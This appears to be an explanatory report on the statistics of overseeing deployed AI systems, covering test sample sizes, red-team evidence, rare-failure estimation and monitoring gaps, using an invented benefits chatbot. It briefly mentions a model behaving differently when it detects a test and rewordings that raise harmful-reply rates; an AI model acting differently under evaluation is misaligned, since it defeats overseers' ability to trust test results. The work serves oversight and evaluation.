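# Test results, logs, incident records and monitoring as evidence for overseeing deployed AI systems

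## Probabilistic systems and the evidence their overseers ask for

A conventional tax program returns the same figure every time a clerk enters the same income. Many AI systems are instead probabilistic, which means they draw their output for a given input from a range of possible outputs. A chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a great deal of existing text, may word its reply to the same question differently each time, and sometimes the substance changes too. A description of its behaviour therefore has to give rates, such as how often it produces a particular kind of reply.

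Overseers of a deployed probabilistic system need to know how often it fails, as well as whether it can fail. Test results, logs, incident records and continuous monitoring provide measured evidence about this. The main alternative is expert judgement.

### One question, two answers

Suppose a woman who receives help with her rent asks a government chatbot whether she must report a few hours of paid work. The chatbot replies that she must. An hour later, with the program unchanged, her neighbour types the same words and is told that small earnings do not matter.

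The cause is the way a language model writes text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. If "must" has a probability of 97 per cent and "need" (as in "need not") has 3 per cent, the software will pick "need" about three times in a hundred, and the rest of the sentence will follow from that word. A setting called the temperature controls the draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. At temperature 0 the software should always pick the most likely token.

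Some variation remains even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which its chips add up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for grammar and translation, therefore treats temperature 0 as a way to reduce variation rather than eliminate it.

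*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives some idea of the size of the effect in two small, older models. On exact repeats at temperature 0, one produced distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs and the other in about 9 per cent. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Differently worded answers can mean the same thing, but the meaning can change too. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes an experiment in which researchers asked free versions of ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 research hypotheses was true or false. Several hypotheses were judged true five times and false five times. The researchers used ChatGPT-3.5 in 2024 and ChatGPT-5 mini in 2025, so the exact figures have little bearing on current models.

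One answer is a poor guide to the failure rate, which is the share of uses in which a defined failure occurs. Suppose one chatbot fails in 1 answer in 100 and another in 1 in 10,000. The first will answer a single question well with a probability of 99 per cent and the second with a probability of 99.99 per cent, so a good answer hardly helps to tell them apart. A bad answer is stronger evidence, because it proves that the failure can happen and is a hundred times as likely to come from the first chatbot. But that ratio holds only if the tester picked the question without knowing how the chatbot would answer it. A bad answer reported in a newspaper has usually come to light because somebody went looking for it or suffered from it, and a busy service will produce such an answer at either failure rate.

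Rates can be steady even when individual answers vary. *CIVI* (2026), a benchmark of questions on civic information, ran the same 410 questions three times and found that a model's accuracy differed by only 2.2 percentage points, on average, between its best and worst runs.

Different faults can also produce the same failure rate. A chatbot that gets 1 answer in 100 wrong may occasionally err on any question, or it may get one question in a hundred wrong every time because it relies on an old rule. Repeating a question exposes the first fault, but it exposes the second only if the tester happens to choose an affected question and knows the current rule. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It found both kinds of fault, including a handful of clear failures of consistency and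 chatbots that presented outdated information as current.

### A benefits-advice assistant

In an invented example, a public agency runs an assistant that answers 300,000 enquiries a month about welfare benefits. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider is the company that developed the system and supplies it under its own name. About 1 answer in 100 contains an ordinary error, such as a missing form or an old telephone number, which makes 3,000 a month. Most of these waste an afternoon of somebody's time. A seriously harmful answer might wrongly tell a claimant that she has no right of appeal, and she might lose months of income as a result. The agency tolerates 1 seriously harmful answer in 10,000, or 30 a month.

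That tolerance is a decision about how much harm is acceptable, and measurement cannot determine it. Measurement can help the agency judge whether the true rate is above or below it, but this takes a large sample. An official who reads 100 randomly chosen answers should expect to find about one ordinary error. But even if serious errors were ten times as common as the agency allows, at 300 a month, she would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. She needs to read many more answers to put a useful upper confidence bound on the rate of serious errors.

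Assistants of this sort already exist. The US government launched America.gov in September 2026. According to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026), it uses more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits and eligibility. In Britain, users asked GOV.UK Chat 26,000 questions in two pilots. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the chatbot's latest accuracy as 90 per cent, up from 76 per cent at the earliest benchmark.

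An error rate of 1 in 100 is low compared with these results. On questions about SNAP, the main US food-assistance programme, the best general-purpose model in Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* was right 71.7 per cent of the time in June 2026. Vals AI has since retired the test as saturated, which suggests that newer models do better. These percentages measure different things. The British assessors accept an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, and many of the answers they reject deal with part of the question correctly. An agency that counted only false statements would report a lower failure rate for the same system. An overseer therefore has to ask what counted as a failure before drawing conclusions from a failure rate.

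### Who does the overseeing

The oversight function is the person, team or body whose job is to check a deployed system and who can make its operator change, restrict or stop it. It may be inside or outside the organisation that runs the system.

The benefits agency's internal audit team is an example of the first. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging in AI systems, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining and evaluating objective evidence. Under the draft, an audit is internal if an organisation conducts it on itself or commissions it for itself.

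Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, working from outside as regulators do, compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56 per cent of cases, and that one chatbot did so in over 80 per cent. This rate gave the authority grounds for a public warning, whereas one odd recommendation would have proved very little.

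The third example is an outside evaluator, an organisation with the expertise to examine a system and no stake in its success. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access like that of an employee, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Publication does not by itself stop a model, so an evaluator is fully an oversight function only where its findings can force a change. All these bodies differ a good deal in their legal powers.

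### The four artefacts

The evidence an overseer can ask for is an artefact, meaning a durable record of a system's behaviour that someone other than its maker can examine. A test result is the scored outcome of running the system on chosen inputs under stated conditions. A log is an automatic, time-ordered record of events in the system's operation. An incident record is a report of a particular harm or near miss, with its circumstances, cause and remedy. Continuous monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use, and its artefact is the series of measurements, which the overseer compares with an expected level.

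| Artefact | Question it helps to settle | Who produces it | When it exists | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | How often does the system fail on these inputs, under these conditions? | Provider, deployer or outside evaluator | Usually before release, and after any later round of testing | Real users ask things that the test leaves out |
| Log | What happened in this case, and in what order? | The system's own software, as provider and deployer have set it up | From first use until someone deletes it | A wrong answer looks the same as a right one; entries may lie scattered across several systems |
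| Incident record | What harm occurred, why, and what did anyone do about it? | Staff, affected people or journalists, and then investigators | Only after somebody notices and reports | Harm that nobody connects with the system; cases that never make the news |
| Continuous monitoring | Has the system's behaviour moved away from the expected level? | Deployer or provider | Throughout use, once there is a baseline | The correct answer often arrives late or never, so the measure may follow something easier to count |

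A single serious error shows how the kinds of evidence in the table differ. The assistant tells a man that he has three months to appeal against a decision when he has only one. If the provider's test included a question about appeal deadlines, the fault may have shown up before release as a few wrong answers among many repeats. The log will contain his question, the reply and the time, and perhaps the version of the model and the guidance page it used, but nothing to mark the reply as wrong. An incident record will exist only if he misses the deadline, complains, and somebody traces the mistake back to the assistant, and any of these steps can easily fail to happen. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on 22,000 pairs of questions and answers about British public services, describes the consequences of misinformation in this field as potentially severe and "likely invisible".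 If the agency monitors the assistant by having staff check 500 randomly chosen answers a week, then at the tolerated rate they would find a serious error about once in twenty weeks, and it would most probably not be this one.

Expert judgement differs from all four because qualified people reach a conclusion by weighing a case, without a fixed rule that turns the evidence into a verdict. METR (2026) supplied this kind of judgement when it reviewed the argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development in a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. A count of failures could not have replaced that review, because the catastrophe in question has not happened. However, two careful reviewers may disagree about the same evidence, whereas two people who add up the same scored test should get the same total. Experts often score tests too. At the Government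 Digital Service, subject experts assess answers alongside automated tools, and their marks feed into a rate, which is a test result. Experts' accuracy should also be measured in both roles.

### How mature the methods are

The most systematic survey of this field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The team set out to collect the difficulties that practitioners meet. They began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, based partly on suggestions from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 invited outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, but an appendix gives a total of over 250 participants,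 and the acknowledgements give about 200 outside experts. The reading list meanwhile grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

The result is a set of six monitoring categories. Applied to the benefits assistant, they look like this:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended? The agency would follow the share of correct answers.
- Operational: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? Outages and response times belong here.
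- Human factors: is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? Claimants may misread an answer that is correct.
- Security: can it withstand attack and misuse? In the GOV.UK Chat pilots there were 508 attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful reply, all of which failed.
- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant laws, standards and directives?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing? For the agency this could mean finding out whether more eligible people claim what they are due.

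The categories group monitoring by what is monitored, while the four artefacts are types of record, so one artefact can fall under several categories. A log, for example, can serve both security and compliance.

The overall finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are still "nascent". For example, Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any measurement after deployment, which would include a single evaluation, while the ISO/IEC draft reserves the word for ongoing observation. One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Incident databases also each apply their own criteria. An overseer who asks a provider for "monitoring data" may therefore receive anything from one evaluation to a record of ongoing observation, so it is better to specify the measurement, the interval and the expected level.

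This evidence is qualitative. The organisers chose who came to the two smaller workshops, nobody recorded the sessions, and the quotations come from notes. The survey can show that experienced people lack agreed methods, but not how often monitoring fails in practice or which gap does the most damage. Its literature stops at June 2025, so it misses later work on guidance. For example, the Dutch consumer and markets authority planned to finish joint guidelines with the data protection authority on chatbots in customer service and public communication in the autumn of 2026 (ACM, 2026). The newest forms of oversight still lack rules. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what evaluators working inside an AI company should be able to see or how they should report their findings.

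## What a test result shows about a failure rate

A short calculation gives the number of answers the agency's official would have to read, without finding a serious error, to put a useful bound on the failure rate.

### The bound after a clean run

Suppose the agency puts 1,000 test questions to its assistant and finds no seriously harmful answers. If the assistant fails each question with probability p, it gets through n questions without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, provided the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the probability of no failures in 1,000 questions is about 0.004 per cent, so the agency can dismiss that rate. At 1 in 10,000, the probability is about 90 per cent, so the agency should expect to see no failures even if the assistant does fail at that rate.

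The 95 per cent upper confidence bound lies between these two rates, at the point where a clean run has a probability of exactly 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

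| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Serious errors a month still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95 per cent | about 8,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 per cent | about 900 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 per cent | about 90 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | about 30 |

A thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with a rate of serious errors thirty times higher than the agency tolerates. The agency needs about 30,000 clean tests to support its tolerance of 1 in 10,000, and staff who check 500 answers a week would take more than a year to complete them.

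The 5 per cent in the formula is the chance that a system with a failure rate exactly at the bound would show no failures in the test. It is not the probability that this assistant's failure rate is above the bound, which also depends on what the agency knew about the assistant before the test.

An assistant that only just meets the tolerance will almost always fail the test, since it has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 questions without a serious error. Even an assistant ten times better than the tolerance would fail about a quarter of the time. The agency can allow one failure and still support the same bound if it asks about 47,400 questions, or two failures if it asks about 63,000. The assistant that is ten times better would pass the one-failure test 92 per cent of the time. But the agency has to decide how many failures to allow before testing starts. A tester who starts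 again after every failure will eventually get a clean run from almost any system, so that run would not support the bound.

The rule of three gives upper bounds that are too low when serious errors are sorted into many kinds, because each kind is another chance for a fairly common error to go unseen by luck. Suppose the agency distinguishes 20 kinds, sees three of them in 30,000 tests, and wants an upper bound on the rate of each of the other 17. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) starts from an adjusted bound of log(M/α)/n, where M is the number of kinds, n is the number of tests and α is 0.05. For the agency this is about 1 in 5,000 for each unseen kind, twice the rule-of-three figure. The paper gives ways to tighten the bound, but also proves that no method that is valid in every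 case can improve on it by much when most kinds remain unseen.

All these figures depend on the tester drawing questions independently from the mix that users will ask, keeping the system's configuration fixed, and scoring the answers accurately (Zhao, 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*). If the scorer misses half of the serious errors, for instance, the true bound is twice as high.

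Many tests are not designed to meet the first condition, because their purpose is to find faults that engineers can repair. A tester with that aim rightly picks hard or suspicious questions, but the number of faults she finds is not a failure rate. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

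### How far a result should move an overseer

A clean run rules out failure rates above the upper bound but not those below it. An overseer may also want to know how much the run should change her mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model.

One of the paper's measures is false certification, the probability that a model with harm rate p produces no harmful output in a test of n prompts, which is again (1 − p)^n. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to 1 in 100 such prompts has a 0.5 per cent chance of producing no harmful output on the whole set, but at 1 in 1,000 the chance is 59.4 per cent. Keeping false certification below 5 per cent takes 299 prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 2,995 at 1 in 1,000.

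The other measure, the likelihood ratio, compares two hypotheses. In Kaur's main example, these are that the model has a certain harm rate and that it has half that rate. The ratio is the probability of the test result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. An overseer multiplies her prior odds for the higher rate by this ratio to get her updated odds. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A clean run on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so her probability for the higher rate should fall only from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent. The table gives the figures for other rates.

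| Higher rate (the alternative is half of it) | Chance of a clean run at the higher rate | Clean run multiplies the odds on the higher rate by | One failure multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 per cent | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4 per cent | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9 per cent | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 per cent | 0.997 | 1.99 |

When an overseer compares a possible failure rate with half that rate, a clean run of 520 prompts provides almost no evidence about rare harms, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. Kaur calculates that the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is 1.33 in 1,000, and that the clean run is stronger above this rate. At 1 in 100, the clean run carries 1.4 times as much weight as one failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. One failure also favours the lower rate in this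 case, because the overseer should expect about five failures at 1 in 100 and between two and three at half that rate. The two results favour different rates, with the clean run as the stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between about 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000.

The required ratio depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay should ask for a ratio of 0.01. It takes 92,097 clean tests to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that rate by this standard. The agency's 30,000 tests meet a weaker standard, which requires only that a clean run be unlikely at the tolerated rate, not that the tests distinguish that rate from one half as large.

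Because every tester has a limited budget, there is a limit to how much one result can shift the odds, which Kaur calls the evidential ceiling. A clean run on a fixed set of prompts gives the strongest evidence of safety that the set can provide, and rescoring the same answers cannot raise that limit. A benchmark can supply the required evidence only for rates above roughly −ln(τ)/(N(1 − r)), where N is the largest feasible number of independent tests, r is the lower rate as a fraction of the higher one, and τ is the required likelihood ratio. With 100,000 tests, and a requirement only that a clean run halve the odds, this boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur concludes that developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The figure of 100,000 tests is an assumption, and cheaper testing would lower the boundary in proportion. The benefits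 agency's tolerance is above the boundary.

Skilled testers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. If a team's campaign would succeed 90 per cent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 per cent of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed campaign is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, and estimating real ones requires trying the same procedure on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable. If the campaign would succeed 90 per cent of the time against both, its failure is no evidence of which kind of model the team is testing. The team also cannot count each prompt as a separate trial, because it chooses each one based on the last reply.

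Kaur also audited eight published test suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to limit the chance of false certification to 5 per cent at a harm rate of 1 in 100. None has the 2,995 needed at 1 in 1,000, since the largest contains 2,100. Comparing two models is harder than setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. If a new model halves a harm rate of 1 in 100, the chance of detecting the improvement ranges from 14.9 per cent with the smallest suite to 59.3 per cent with the largest. An 80 per cent chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. These calculations use only the size of each suite and assumed harm rates, so they show what tests of these sizes can support but do not assess the quality of the questions. The suites also measure different things. The smallest, XSTest, checks whether models refuse harmless requests, while the largest, SafetyBench, is a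 multiple-choice test.

### More questions or more runs

A tester who can collect 10,000 answers could ask 10,000 questions once each, or 1,000 questions ten times each. Suppose she chooses the second option and 100 answers are wrong. The failure rate in the test is then 1 per cent.

Suppose a tester asks a system 1,000 questions ten times each and 100 of the answers are wrong. If the errors are occasional slips that could occur on any question, she has about 10,000 independent trials, and the 95 per cent interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. If the same ten questions fail every time, she knows the failure rate on her 1,000 questions exactly, but for other questions of the same sort she has only 1,000 trials with ten failures. The interval then runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, and asking each question another hundred times would not narrow it.

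Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published as NIST AI 800-3, give the two quantities names. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. With n questions and k runs of each, the variance of the average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is roughly

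(variance between questions)/n + (variance between runs of the same question)/(n × k)

A model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions is uncertain only because results vary between runs. Its accuracy on similar questions is also uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of them. More runs reduce only the first uncertainty, while more questions reduce both. The tester therefore has to separate the two before she can say how certain a score is or decide how to spend the rest of her budget. For example, the small differences that *CIVI* found were between runs, so they do not show how a model would have scored on 410 other questions.

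Using data from 22 models on three well-known benchmarks, NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models scored about 83 per cent on average. The models tended to get a given word problem about simple tables consistently right or consistently wrong, but they were more likely to change their answers between runs on questions about the validity of logical arguments. The average score does not show this difference, which matters to anyone trying to fix the fault.

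Keller's team made these estimates with generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that gives each question its own difficulty and each AI model its own level of ability. The intervals were narrower than those from simple averages, but the method requires more assumptions about the data. An agency without a statistician can take the average score for each question and calculate the interval from the spread of those averages. NIST confirms that this is valid for generalized accuracy, though less precise. An overseer usually wants generalized accuracy, because claimants will also ask questions that are not in the test. But generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test, and it does not show whether claimants ask such questions.

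### Related prompts

Test writers often lengthen a short list of prompts by adding reworded versions of each one. If the assistant gets one version of a question right, it will probably get the others right too, so each further version adds less information than a new question would. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same question, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones.

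Suppose the agency's 30,000 tests consist of 3,000 questions in ten versions each. With a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the tests are equivalent to about 15,800 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 5,500, and a run with no failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 1 in 1,800 instead of 1 in 10,000. Kaur warns that the correction is an approximation and recommends calculating the final interval with a model that represents the dependence directly. A run with no failures also provides no data for estimating the correlation between failures, so the agency would have to take it from an earlier test, perhaps one that counted ordinary errors, or assume a cautious value.

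Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how easy it is to lose track of what is being counted. It reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. As Kaur points out, the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. Its figures support an interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, but they are not enough to work out the share of responses that are harmful, which is the rate users encounter.

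It is even harder to decide what counts as a trial for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Testers sometimes divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task with four milestones and ten failed attempts at each. The tester wants 97.5 per cent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones, or 185 with a more precise calculation. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only ten. These figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared position, and the test does not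 check this.

### Tighter figures for rare failures

Running thirty thousand tests may be practical, but a tolerance of 1 in a million would require three million. Several groups have looked for ways to use fewer tests, mostly by making failures more common in the test and then correcting the estimate for that increase.

This correction is called importance sampling. Suppose questions about appeals make up 1 per cent of enquiries and the agency suspects that most serious errors occur there. It can devote half of a 10,000-question test to appeals and count each failure among them as one-fiftieth of a failure. If there are failures to find, this gives a much more precise estimate than a plain test of the same size. If the test finds no failures, the agency is worse off than after a plain test with the same result, because it has asked only 5,000 questions about everything else. Undiscovered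 errors there could still bring the overall rate to about 6 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 10,000 after the plain test. This method lowers the upper bound only if the agency is right about where the failures are.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used a program to learn which questions a model tends to get wrong. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were highly concentrated. In one problem, 82 per cent of a model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. The team sampled more of the versions that models tended to get wrong, which cut the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of up to 156. Two models that both scored above 99.9 per cent on the same problem had failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 per cent. The method needs questions that a program can vary systematically,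 a known right answer for each, and enough failures to learn from. Only some benefits enquiries meet the first two conditions, such as those where a rule depends on age or income.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful reply when the same request is repeated. One model's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests, but with plain sampling, 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of them. The paper's method needs fewer samples. It alters a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, samples from the altered version, and weights each reply by its probability under the original. The results matched those of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability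 of around 1 in 10,000.

The technique requires a reliable automatic judge of harm and access to the model's internal workings, which a deployer who rents a model through the internet does not have. Its estimate also applies only to the exact wording tested. For one request, harmless-looking rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

Another method works from outside the model, but it has a different limitation. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can be split into four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. Each step starts from the most extreme cases of the step before and needs few samples. They estimated the probability of extremely long replies with as few as 200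 queries. However, they generated the prompts artificially because the mathematics required it, and they warn that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion from the internal activity of very small models. Some existing methods never found the event and returned an estimate of zero. Another tended to overestimate the probability, which an overseer of catastrophic risks might prefer. An overseer who receives such an estimate should therefore ask whether the method tends to err high or low.

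*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, rather than estimate that probability. The method searches for harmful replies and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. For one dangerous request, sampling on a fixed budget found no harmful replies and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2 per cent, while the search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. Because the bound is a minimum for a single prompt, it can show that a system is not perfectly safe, but it cannot show that the system is safe enough.

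The plain test of 30,000 questions therefore remains the benefits agency's soundest way to get evidence that the failure rate is within its tolerance. The newer methods are more useful for finding serious errors and then measuring how common they are.

### What a test report has to state

Official guidance on reporting is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft gives voluntary guidance on choosing and running a benchmark, and on analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the draft for outside evaluators. It recommends that they record every change they make to a test along the way, with the reason and the effect on the results, and check automated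 scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the reports included the information about related prompts that a reader would need to interpret the figures.

An overseer can use a test result only if the report covers the following points.

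| Item | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The model, its standing instructions and the guidance pages it draws on, with dates | The result may belong to a system that no longer exists |
| Settings | Temperature, length limits and any tools the system could use | Nobody can repeat the test, and the live service may run differently |
| Sampling of inputs | Where the questions came from, who chose them and how, and which are versions of one another | A fault-finding exercise passes for a failure rate |
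| Repeated runs | The number of answers to each question, and whether the count of failures is by question or by answer | Ten answers to one question pass for ten trials |
| Scoring rule | The definition of a failure, who or what applied it, and how often it agreed with human experts | Two reports with the same percentage describe different things |
| Interval | The number of failures and of trials, the upper bound, and the allowance for related questions | "No failures found" could mean 50 tests or 50,000 |
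| Excluded runs | How many, why, and whether the tester decided before seeing the answers | Failures disappear from the count |

Every change to the system weakens a claim about its reliability. Zhao recommends tying each such claim to a version and saying which changes would call for a new assessment. If the agency's provider replaces the model, 30,000 tests of the old model without a failure are not automatically evidence about the new one.

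Excluded runs are easy to overlook, and when failures are rare they can change the result. Testers have good reason to exclude some runs, such as those where a network fault cut off the reply. But suppose a tester finds one serious error in 30,000 answers and excludes it as a technical glitch. Counting that error raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300, and the assistant no longer meets the agency's tolerance. Exclusions can also make a system look worse. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to measure. They reported this, so readers can see that their failure rates come from the less reliable combinations.

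## Whether a test predicts behaviour in use

Even if the benefits agency's assistant answers 30,000 test questions without a serious error, it may do worse in use. Claimants may ask different questions from those in the test. The model may have learned the test's answers during training, or it may behave differently when it detects a test. Overseers should check for each problem separately, because fixing one may not fix the others. For example, keeping the questions secret helps prevent the model from being trained on the answers, but it doesn't make the questions more like those claimants ask.

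### Test questions and real ones

OpenAI tests new models on Challenging Prompts, a collection taken from real conversations in which its models had misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared results on this collection with rates in ChatGPT conversations. For two kinds of misbehaviour, the collection failed to show whether the rate in real conversations rose or fell between GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.1. The share of unsafe replies about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent on the challenging prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real conversations. Neither model produced any extremist content on the challenging prompts, but the rate in real conversations rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000.

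Rewording a test's instructions can change the result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks for agents. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change their bookings or issue refunds. The Princeton University team ran each task five times. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with deliberate tool failures and with changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

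| Property | What the twelve measures cover | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four measures) | Whether repeated runs succeed or fail together, use the same actions in the same order, and cost the same | Outcomes varied between runs in all models; smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
| Robustness (three) | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but many did worse after rewording |
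| Predictability (three) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, and whether it is higher for successes than for failures | The match improved in recent models; on GAIA, the ability to tell successes from failures did not |
| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation |

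The measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs in which the agent succeeds. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all five succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, which keeps consistency separate from accuracy.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score. That score is a plain average of the first three properties in the table, so a different weighting could give a different trend. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each. An earlier round covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on that round to recommend that testers treat repeated runs as a basic requirement and vary the wording of prompts. Reworded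 questions add little to the effective sample size, but the benefits agency needs some to find out whether its assistant's answers depend on the wording.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two properties, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. The benefits assistant only answers questions, so the four properties in the table are enough.

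Errors in the test can also distort these measures. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton team used the other 26. Models appeared better at judging their own success on those 26 than on all 50. When the answer key is wrong, a model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident.

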